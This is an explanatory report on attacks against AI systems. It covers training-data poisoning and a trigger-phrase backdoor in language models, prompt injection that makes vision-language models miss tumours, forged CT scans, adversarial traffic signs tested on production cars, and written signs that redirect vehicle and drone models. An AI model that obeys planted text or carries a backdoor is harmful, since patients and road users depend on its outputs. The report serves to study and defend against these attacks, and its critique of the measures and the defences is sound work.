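The right baseline for the last column is the model with clean fine-tuning. Against that baseline, the poison cut Llama 2 70B's vaccine recommendations from 86.6% of patients to 2.5%. The unaltered model recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients, so a comparison with it would make the poison seem to have almost no effect.

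Newer models were still vulnerable to poisoning, though the results don't fully support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that they are no more robust. Llama 3.3's results on the drug pair fit that conclusion, as do the ultrasound results: poisoned GPT-4o ordered an ultrasound for 97% of patients, compared with 77% for poisoned GPT-4. But GPT-4o resisted somewhat better on vaccines and drugs.

These effects are far larger than the 4.8 points that Alber and colleagues found, but the share of poisoned training data was also far larger. The poisoned models in the table appear to have learned only from malicious examples. With mixed training sets, bad recommendations increased with the share of poisoned examples, and for some scans they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. The study therefore shows what someone who controls the fine-tuning can do, but it is weak evidence about what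 an outsider could do by slipping in a few bad examples.

Yang and colleagues also report that poisoning did little or no damage to GPT-4o's scores on medical exams, though some of the drops are too large to be chance. On one exam, the model trained on poisoned vaccine examples scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart 73.6%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points on each. A hospital would still be unlikely to notice the drop, because it would have no clean counterpart for comparison and 69.9% is an unremarkable score.

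Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned models tended to have larger changes in their parameters, but judging what is large again requires a clean model for comparison. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success on poisoned, fine-tuned GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on average, but by only 17 points on Llama 3.3, and much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker had planned for rewording. The team recommends using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources.

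### Share or number

Alber and colleagues measure the false text they planted as a share of the training data, and they use that share to estimate how many false articles an attacker would need for a model trained on more text. The largest version of Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as their own model, so they calculate that an attacker would need 40,000 false articles instead of 2,000. If that is right, larger training sets offer some protection.

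Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such protection in a different kind of attack. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach it to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For those largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share in the vaccine experiment.

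The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't have seen this because they kept the training set the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together.

Gibberish is a convenient test because it is harmless and easy to measure, but it differs from a medical claim. The trigger phrase is presumably absent from ordinary text, so clean documents never contradict what the model learns about it. True text about vaccines does contradict a false claim about them, and a bigger collection contains more of that text. The number of false articles needed may therefore grow with the collection. The 250-document result shows that a model can learn something from a tiny share of its training text,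 but not that 250 false articles would change a model's answers about a vaccine.

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. They kept the share of biased text constant, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much of it as the smallest, but the models ended up about equally biased. If only the number of biased passages mattered, the bias should have grown with model size, unless it was already close to its maximum. This suggests that share does matter for opinions and claims, but none of these studies tested this directly by giving models of different sizes the same number of false medical articles.

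Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. After Graf and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models receive, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. But continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. So the 4.8-point rise in harmful content that Alber and colleagues measured in raw models may well be smaller in a finished chatbot.

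### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that has learned a false claim won't necessarily act on it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with capital cities, training eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program ask each model yes-or-no questions and use the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The program picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of rounds, but it picked other wrong cities more often because the models gave inconsistent answers after learning the falsehood. In the worst case, overall accuracy fell by 26 points.

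Correcting the false claims didn't always repair the decisions based on them. In one experiment, false statements about capital cities had replaced the true ones in a model's training data, and the researchers then trained the model on the truth. Afterward it preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but a program using its answers was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With a clean model that had received the same extra training, the program was right 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, which is closer to what an outsider could do, since planting false articles doesn't remove accurate ones. These results may not carry over to prescriptions, but a developer who fixes a poisoned medical model should test its recommendations as well as its facts.

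None of these studies documents a real case of someone poisoning a medical model. In all of them, the researchers trained or altered the models themselves. A real case would be hard to recognise, because a planted page can look just like an honest mistake. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for clinical oversight of these models, medical systems that look up documents or act as agents often face a more pressing risk from instructions hidden in retrieved material than from poisoned training data.

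## Cancer scans altered to mislead software and doctors

Text hidden in or beside a medical scan can make a model overlook a tumour, much as inserted text steered chatbots towards the wrong drug in the Asan experiment. A doctor who looks at the image can still see the tumour. But an attacker can also alter the scan itself, adding or erasing a tumour before anyone reads it, so that the doctor and the software both work from the same false image.

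### Text that makes a model overlook a tumour

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether added text could make such models miss cancers. The study used images from 18 patients, each with a conspicuous tumour confirmed by tissue examination. Nine were CT, MRI or ultrasound images of the liver, and the others were endoscopy images, microscope slides and photographs of melanomas. The team tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, but excluded Gemini 1.5, whose safety rules kept it from reading radiology images.

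The researchers asked each model to describe the image, with and without text telling it to report nothing wrong. They put the text in the user's message, the image, or another image sent just before, and some of it was hard for a person to see. A physician then recorded whether each answer reported the tumour.

The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that failed to report the lesion. The attack success rate here is the rise in that rate, in percentage points, when the researchers added the text, rather than the usual share of successful attempts. The last column of the table divides that rise by the largest rise possible. This gives a rough estimate of the share of tumours that a model missed because of the attack, out of those it would otherwise have found.

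| Model | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, attack | Attack success rate | Share of findings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33 points | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 points | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 points | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 points | 86% |

(The paper gives 33 points for Claude 3 Opus, although its two miss rates differ by 35.)

The study's two measures, the miss rate under attack and the attack success rate, can each mislead on their own. Reka Core's miss rate of 92% under attack looks like the worst result, but the model missed 41% of tumours without any interference. The attack success rate corrects for that, but it is limited by how many tumours the model would otherwise have found, so a model that missed every tumour would have a rate of zero. Reka Core's miss rate rose by 51 percentage points out of a possible 59, and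 GPT-4o's rose by 67 out of a possible 78. Both models therefore lost about 86% of what they would have found, and Reka Core's lower attack success rate reflects poorer detection before the attack rather than better resistance to it.

The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only three patients for each type of image. The 2024 preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, covered only the nine liver patients and reported an attack success rate of 36% for Reka Core, rather than 51%. All 18 patients also had cancer, so a model that called every image cancerous would have got a perfect score. For the same reason, the study can't show whether text can make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

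### Newer models and false alarms

All four of those models date from 2024. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested three that were on sale in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers asked them to classify 52 magnified skin images, 26 of invasive melanomas and 26 of harmless moles, as benign or malignant. They then added a one-word wrong diagnosis to the picture, to the image file's metadata, or to both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%.

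Scores near zero mean that the models almost always repeated the planted word, whatever the image showed. If the word had only confused them, they would still have been right about half the time, because there were two possible answers.

The researchers describe this as a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to plant the opposite one. The models were also only slightly better than chance at the task without the attack, so the word may have changed their answers because they got little information from the images. Weak performance can't be the whole explanation, since text also made models miss conspicuous tumours in the earlier study.

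Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show the problem with the attack success rate even more clearly than Reka Core's. Gemini correctly classified all 26 harmless moles before the attack, but called every one malignant with the planted word. Its miss rate for melanomas rose only 15 points, because it already missed 22 of the 26 with no attack and the word could hide only four more. Claude Opus 4.7 missed ten melanomas with no attack and all 26 with the word, a rise of 62 points, which makes Gemini look four times as robust on this measure.

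In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies. Without an attack, the median model reported a tumour in 41% of the tumour-free studies. Text that human reviewers couldn't see raised the median to 84%, and a visible false report raised the rate to 100% for every model. A defensive instruction against the invisible text lowered the median only to 67%, and three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free study.

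Resistance varies between models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short video clips from operations and colonoscopies, with tasks such as spotting polyps and bleeding. When false text stayed on screen throughout a clip, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and it occasionally warned that the text didn't match the video.

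According to heise online's *AI in medicine*, researchers led from Mainz and Dresden found that ordinary text on microscope images, such as a handwritten label or a watermark, can sway a model in the same way as deliberate interference. Many legitimate images contain text, so a hospital can't treat all text in an image as a sign of attack.

### Tumours added to and erased from CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel used software to add lung tumours to some real CT scans and erase them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The software had added tumours to 30 and erased them from 30, and the other 20 were untouched.

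The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with erased tumours healthy. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so lack of skill doesn't explain these errors. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up. Afterwards, only one of the three radiologists mentioned anything odd, which was some visual noise where the software had erased a tumour.

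The team then told the three radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still diagnosed cancer in 60% of readings of scans with added tumours (9 of 15) and missed it in 87% of readings of scans with erased tumours (13 of 15). These percentages are rough because each is based on only five scans.

The warning helped radiologists more with added tumours than with erased ones, probably because an added tumour gives them something to examine, while an erased one leaves only normal-looking tissue. They recognised the erasure in 2 of 30 judgements about places where the software had erased a tumour, and reported an erasure in 5 of 23 judgements about untouched places. One radiologist also examined ten cruder forgeries and ten real tumours, and caught every forgery but called three of the real tumours fake.

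Mirsky and colleagues also ran the altered scans through a lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. They write that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but a table in the paper shows it still finding cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the attack had erased. The same table gives the radiologists' failure rate for erased tumours as 90% instead of 94%. By either set of numbers, the attack fooled the software about as often as it fooled the doctors.

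The attack falsified the scans themselves, and the model read them much as an expert did. A classic adversarial example, by contrast, exploits a quirk of the model. Making the model better at finding tumours would not help, and might make it more likely to report an added one.

The researchers also ran a covert penetration test, a trial attack meant to expose weaknesses, at a working hospital, where they intercepted and changed CT scans on the internal network. The test shows that an attacker could get a false scan in front of a radiologist there, but a test at one site is little evidence of how many other hospitals are exposed. The paper reports no case of a criminal doing this.

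Convincing false images have become easier to produce since the 2019 study, which relied on purpose-built software. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that take written requests can now add or remove lesions in real scans with high fidelity.

Radiologists also have trouble spotting fake X-rays made by general image generators. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of which ChatGPT had made. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew the set contained fakes, they told real X-rays from fake ones with 75% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their years of experience made no difference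 to their accuracy.

Images from newer generators are harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged whether each chest X-ray was real or synthetic. They recognised 45% of the synthetic images, and only 34% of those based on a real, normal X-ray. Both X-ray studies used wholly generated images and tested whether readers could tell them from real ones, so they don't measure how often a doctor would misdiagnose a patient whose own scan had been altered. The images based on real X-rays, which were the hardest to detect, come closest to that situation.

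### What a doctor's review can catch

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that doctors check highly critical decisions, though they didn't test how well this works. The reasoning is sound for the text attack because the hidden text doesn't change how the tumour looks, so a doctor can find the tumour without noticing the text. This is true even when the text is in the file's metadata, where nobody reading the image would see it.

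The protection depends on the doctor examining the original image and forming an independent opinion. It is lost when the doctor receives only the model's written report, or when a clinic uses the model to select which scans a doctor sees. The report may also show little sign of an attack. In the skin cancer study, attacks left the models' descriptions of everything except the diagnosis largely unchanged and did not lower their average stated confidence. Many people who send skin photographs to a chatbot have no medical training, so even seeing the original image does little to protect them.

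Zhang and colleagues go further and argue, without having tested any surgeons, that human oversight of the video display is not a sufficient safeguard in surgery, because false text can resemble a routine instrument reading. Their argument that surgeons could overlook the text is convincing, but a surgeon who is looking at a bleeding vessel doesn't need to notice the text to know about the bleeding. The danger is greater when the team relies on the model to detect something nobody else is checking for, such as a sponge left in the abdomen.

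Replacing the doctor with a second program works less well, because both programs usually read the same image. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model review the first one's answer and look for malicious content, but this didn't significantly help three of the four models. Asking the same model again is no better. In the skin cancer study, the attacked models gave the same wrong answer in all three rounds in 98% to 100% of cases.

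In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested a system with two components, one that looked up similar past cases and one that reasoned about the image. They used 344 skin images with misleading text, and two small open models as the reasoner. One safeguard is to raise an alarm when the components disagree. But if the only possible answers are "cancer" and "not cancer", two wrong answers must match, so the alarm misses every case in which both components are wrong. Both were wrong in 35% or 55% of all cases, depending on the order in which the system processed the image. With the worse order, the alarm caught only 29% of the cases in which at least one component was wrong.

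A doctor reading an altered scan is in much the same position as that second component. Another radiologist reading the same file would probably be deceived too, as all three in Mirsky's study were. The doctor needs evidence from outside the file, such as an earlier scan, a repeat scan or a tissue sample. An added tumour often leads to such tests, so someone may discover the deception before treatment, but the patient will already have been badly frightened. If a tumour has been erased, nobody has a reason to order more tests, and the patient may go untreated.

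Training radiologists to be suspicious also has a drawback, because they will mistake some real images for fakes. The four radiologists in the chest X-ray study called 7.6% of the real images synthetic. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, radiologists with the same accuracy would raise about 170 false alarms for every fake they caught, and a busy department would soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Signing scans at the source

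A hospital can instead check whether a scan has changed since the scanner made it. The scanner adds a digital signature, a code it computes from the image data with a secret key. Any program with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if the signed data has changed. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect their attack. It would expose erased and added tumours equally well, however realistic the forgery looks.

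DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has supported digital signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, an overview of security in hospital image systems. The signature is stored in the image file with a certificate identifying the signer, so it stays with the image when the file is moved.

Hospitals have been slow to use digital signatures. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) attributes this to the lack of a widely used system for confirming which keys belong to whom. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some suppliers offered signatures but that they had not seen any in use. One supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told them that even encrypting scans between machines was "not common practice". The 2026 RSNA press release still lists signatures at the moment of capture among its recommended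 solutions, which suggests that they are not yet routine.

Signatures also need maintenance because they typically last only a few years, as computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. A hospital may need to compare a scan with one from a decade ago. Signatures also protect patients only if the software that displays the image checks them.

A valid signature shows only that the image hasn't changed since signing. If the program checked the signature before passing the file to the model, it would detect text that someone had added to a signed scan. The check would miss a misleading label that was already on a microscope slide when it was photographed, as well as text in the user's message, which isn't part of the image.

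For images without a signature, a hospital could use software that looks for traces of forgery. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. Its test images came from twelve known generators, though, and a detector may do worse on images from other generators. Hidden watermarks that break when someone alters the image are another option, but they add noise that could interfere with a diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used them.

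## Altered traffic signs and the cars on sale

Traffic sign recognition software finds and reads signs in the video from a car's camera. Some cars only display the sign to the driver, while others also act on it. The camera takes dozens of pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, so someone who alters the sign has to fool the software repeatedly, at changing distances and angles.

### The stop signs of 2017 and 2018

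The best-known research on altered signs is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team altered a stop sign and filmed it with a smartphone fixed to a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 mph. Their model classified the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled video frames, but had classified an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame. In *Fortune*, Morris (2017) called the research "a troubling preview" of how someone could trick self-driving cars.

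The researchers tested a model they had built themselves, not a self-driving car. The model was a classifier, which chooses a label for a picture that mostly contains one object, and it could choose among only 17 American signs. The researchers cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. When they cropped less exactly, the model chose the speed limit about 70% of the time, although it still failed to choose "stop" about 90% of the time.

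A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a street scene and then label it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the original team's pictures and videos through two standard detectors. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that a detector never frames a sign perfectly, so the alteration shifts and changes size from one image to the next, probably spoiling its effect. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) had already reported that altered signs failed in a similar way in tests that imitated a car driving past them.

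The objection held for about two months, until three of the four sceptics reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) that they had fooled both detectors, though only by changing the sign a great deal. The original team then published *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). Outdoors, two versions of their new attack made one detector miss a stop sign in 63.5% and 72.5% of frames. The more successful version made a second detector, which the team had not designed it for, miss the sign in only 40.2% of frames. The team left open whether the attacks would work on real vehicles.

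The first evidence came from tests on one or two vehicles. In 2020 Claims Journal reported that the security company McAfee had used an altered sign to make a 2016 Tesla speed up. The driver slowed the car safely, and McAfee did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists. Tesla had stopped using cameras from the camera's supplier in 2016, and the supplier's latest camera did not show the same weakness. The University of Maryland, in *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, later publicised an attack that had worked on one "brand-new vehicle". Neither result shows how common the weakness is among cars on sale.

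### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of California, Irvine, carried out the first large test of commercial systems, using four car models. They presented the paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in early 2025. By their estimate, these systems make up at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They listed five models, one of them a decoy, so that readers couldn't match the results to a brand.

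The team tested three published attacks on two kinds of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. The attacks came from the stop-sign research of 2017 and 2018, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and the work the University of Maryland publicised. The team prepared versions of the attacks against two well-known academic detectors. On the real cars, they tried only to hide signs. Not every car read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

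The attack failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The authors also report a 100% success rate against certain functions, so a published attack can reliably defeat a commercial system. But even if the attack succeeded every time in the other two combinations, the average over all 30 would be under 7%, far below the 60% or 70% that the same kinds of attack had reached on academic detectors. The attack that had worked on Maryland's "brand-new vehicle" failed on all four cars.

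Poor copies of the original attacks could also produce low rates, since the attacks' creators had been unable to supply their code when Wang and colleagues asked for it for their 2023 simulation study. But several of the same researchers worked on both studies, and they evidently knew how to reproduce at least the 2018 attack. In the 2023 study, their version hid a stop sign from the original detector in 61.0% of outdoor frames, close to the published 63.5%.

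A more likely explanation is that the attacks were too specific. An alteration designed against one detector exploits the features that detector relies on, and a detector with a different structure and training data may rely on others. Carmakers don't publish their detectors, so attackers have to practise on a substitute and hope the alteration also works on the real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 1,000 simulated scenes. It fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but seven other detectors only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time.

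Two manufacturers' systems may also differ from each other as much as either differs from the academic detector, so an attack's success on one is weak evidence that it will work on the other. The study recorded only two successes, which are too few to show what the vulnerable functions had in common.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that the cars have what they call spatial memorization, which the academic tests had left out. They suggest that it is a major reason for the low success rates.

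Suppose a car's detector finds a stop sign 40 metres ahead in one picture, then misses it in the next few. A system without memory would behave as if the sign had gone. A system with spatial memorization stores the sign and its position when the detector first finds it, and keeps them until the car no longer needs to respond to the sign, which for a stop sign means until the car has passed it. This is useful even if nobody is attacking the car, because a lorry or a branch can block the camera's view.

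An ordinary object tracker, like the one in the 2023 simulation, typically drops an object that has been missing for a set number of frames. With spatial memorization, the car's position determines when the system drops a sign, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign for longer once the system has stored it.

To hide a real sign, the attacker therefore has to fool the detector throughout the car's approach, because the system stores a sign after a single correct detection. For the same reason, a false sign may need to be detected only once.

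In a simplified example, a system gets ten independent looks at a sign, and an attack has a one-half probability of fooling it on each look. To hide a real sign, the attack must work on all ten looks, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A false sign needs to register only once, which has a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Both attacks would score 50% if a researcher counted only the share of frames in which each one worked.

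A camera's misses tend to come in clusters, so its looks at a sign aren't independent. In the extreme case, the attack works on either all ten looks or none, and hiding a sign and faking one each succeed half the time. Actual cars fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced the simple frame count with new measures of success that include the effect of memory. They conclude that hiding a sign is never easier than faking one and can be far harder. The gap is at least 93.8 percentage points in some cases, and 99.8 points in the simplified example. They also found that the usual frame count can be wrong by about 50 points. That is roughly the error in the example, where a score of 50% could mean almost certain failure or almost certain success.

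Ten is a small number of pictures for a car's camera to take of a sign. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers five metres in a little over a third of a second, long enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second to take about 11 pictures. In Wang and colleagues' roadside measurements from 2023, one attack raised a detector's miss rate from 19.9% of frames to 61.8% between 20 and 25 metres from the sign. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 11 at the higher rate would be about 0.5%.

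At twice the speed, the camera would take only five or six pictures over the same distance, and the chance would rise to about 7%. Speed therefore helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign. It can also weaken a defence. *AdROD* (2026) simulated a car approaching an altered stop sign and found that, at high speed, too few frames showed the sign for one version of the defence to start tracking it in time.

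The example also assumes that one detection is enough to store a sign, but a maker could require more. *RACF* (2026) describes a research car that brakes for a stop sign only after detections have accumulated, and Eykholt and colleagues expected in 2017 that a car would take a majority vote over several frames. The table keeps the same ten independent looks, each with a 50% chance of being fooled, and changes only the number of detections required.

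| Detections needed out of ten | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 6 (a majority) | 62.3% | 37.7% |

In this example the two chances always add up to 100%, so a stricter rule makes false signs less likely to register and real signs easier to hide. A carmaker that worries most about running stop signs would reasonably choose a low number and accept some false alarms. That choice is part of why false signs have an advantage over hidden ones.

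Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures, because one of the four cars doesn't store stop signs in this way and still resisted every attack on them. In that car, the attacks presumably failed because they didn't fool the detector often enough. For the other cars, the study can't fully separate the two causes, because the detector and memory are sealed in one system and the tester sees only the final result.

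### Which earlier claims survive

The study's most lasting effect is probably on how researchers measure success. *Seeing isn't Believing* measured an attack by the share of video frames in which it fooled the detector, for both hidden and false signs. That measure made sense for the kind of car that Eykholt and colleagues had in mind. If a car takes a majority vote over ten independent frames, an attack that fools the detector in 84.8% of frames succeeds about 99% of the time. If the car stores a sign after detecting it correctly in just one of those frames, the same attack succeeds only about 19% of the time. The laboratory test didn't include the part of the car that makes this difference, so its result alone can't show whether an attack is a serious danger or fairly unreliable.

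The study also undermines the assumption that attacks that work on academic models are a general danger to cars on sale. The Irvine results rule out treating either of the earlier vehicle tests as typical, but they don't prove those tests wrong. McAfee tested older cars, and the University of Maryland's result may well be accurate for the vehicle in question.

The original finding still holds for ordinary classifiers, despite nearly a decade of progress in image recognition. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2026 test of the same attack method on a speed limit sign photographed from less than five metres away. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. This result doesn't measure how a car would perform.

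In its announcement, *UC Irvine Study Shines Headlights on Consumer Driverless Vehicle Safety Deficiencies*, UC Irvine (2025) went further than the results. It wrote that the researchers had shown attacks that made real signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and made nonexistent signs appear to others. On the real cars, though, the team had tried only to hide signs, and had mostly failed. It inferred its conclusion about false signs from the discovery of the memory and the mathematics that follows from it. The lead author, Ningfei Wang, said in the announcement that the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". That was a reasonable prediction, but in early 2025 the team had not yet shown it on the road.

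### False signs on production cars

Ma and colleagues, including two of the Irvine researchers, tested the prediction later that year. They designed objects that a detector would mistake for traffic signs but most people would not, and drove two production cars from leading brands past them. One car was meant to detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a children crossing sign. The team made ten runs in each set-up, with an observer in the back seat watching the car's display. After each run, they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, so that one success couldn't be counted several times.

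The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Together with the Irvine result, this fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues used a newer attack, different signs and possibly different cars. Their attack also transferred between detectors much better than the older attacks did, averaging 82.7% across eight detectors in simulation, compared with 17.0% for the false sign from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Memory probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

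People saw the objects differently from the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for images of an actual sign. Only 41% thought the team's images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find the objects odd even if they didn't mistake them for signs. The survey used still images, so it doesn't show what a driver would notice at speed.

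A false sign on the display doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision by the car. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit appear on a fast road will ignore it, but a car that obeys signs automatically might brake hard in traffic. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, using a false stop sign and ten runs for each attack. The simulated car stopped in every run of their own attack and in none of the runs of older attacks.

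The older signs failed because the detector recognised them too late. In a separate outdoor comparison, the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only within about 15 metres, while the new one worked from as far as 30. One detection may be enough to put a false sign in memory, but it has to come while the car still has time to react.

### Newer cars, makers and maps

Neither study establishes how today's new cars would perform. The Irvine team tested four models, Ma and colleagues tested two, and a maker can change its detector between model years or through a software update. Both teams also withheld which result belonged to which brand, in Ma's case because of the process of disclosing the weakness to the makers. That is responsible, but owners can't find out whether their car is affected, and outsiders can't check how the makers responded.

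Tests of the whole chain from sign to braking are also rare. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's errors affect how the simulated car drives and therefore what its camera captures next. *AD²* (2026) describes this method as "still rarely adopted" in research on attacks against autonomous driving.

A car with an accurate map of stop signs and speed limits could stop at a sign its camera missed and flag a sign that isn't on the map. But maps go out of date, and roadworks bring temporary limits that maps don't show. If a maker lets the camera override the map so that the car obeys temporary signs, the car could also obey a false one.

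## Written signs that redirect vehicles and drones

Traffic sign recognition software chooses from a fixed list of signs, so a false sign can only make it report a sign on that list. A vision-language model can read any words the camera picks up, and researchers have begun to let these models choose a vehicle's or drone's next move. An attacker may be able to redirect such a machine just by putting up a written sign.

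### How a language model comes to steer

*AirNav* (2026) describes how this works on a drone. At each step, the model receives the operator's written instruction, the drone's position and heading, its moves so far, and current and earlier camera images. The model outputs the next few moves, the drone carries them out, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs "stop" or reaches a step limit. Driving models can work similarly, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that many write a scene description or a chain of reasoning before producing the controls.

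The model usually doesn't control the motors directly. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026), the model plans a series of waypoints, and a separate controller changes the drone's path if a person steps in the way.

The model bases its decision on both the operator's instruction and the words in the picture. A sign can therefore act as an indirect prompt injection, much as text on a web page can redirect an AI agent. But the model can't ignore all the text in the scene, because a car has to obey a "road closed" sign.

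This differs from the attacks on stop signs, which the software misread. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, separates the two cases by where the system first goes wrong. The fault begins in perception if someone interferes with the camera's raw signal, but if the model reads a planted sign correctly and then treats it as a command, the fault lies in the authority it gives the words. Better perception won't fix the second problem, and may make it worse by letting the model read more signs.

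Written words can also make a model misidentify an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. When researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. In these cases, the text gives the model false evidence rather than an order. That difference matters in the best-known study of signs aimed at vehicles and drones.

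### Three tasks in the CHAI study

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested whether written signs could take over the decisions of vehicles and drones. It used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. Software chose the signs' wording and appearance. The attacker in the study can't touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but knows the model's task and standing instructions and can try out signs on it beforehand.

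In the landing task, a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the model must choose the one without people or obstacles. The attacker's sign is on the unsafe roof. The pictures came from a simulator.

The driving task used real street photographs from the public nuScenes collection, with the signs added digitally. The researchers asked the two models a list of questions from DriveLM, an earlier driving project, starting with the important objects in the scene and ending with which actions would be safe. They ran each unaltered scene eleven times and treated the most common answer as the right action, so the standard was the model's own usual behaviour rather than a human driver's judgement.

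The third task used CloudTrack, a system that lets a drone find and follow an object that matches a description. A detector picks out the cars in view, and the vision-language model decides whether one of them is the police car the drone is looking for. The attacker puts text on an ordinary car so that the drone follows it.

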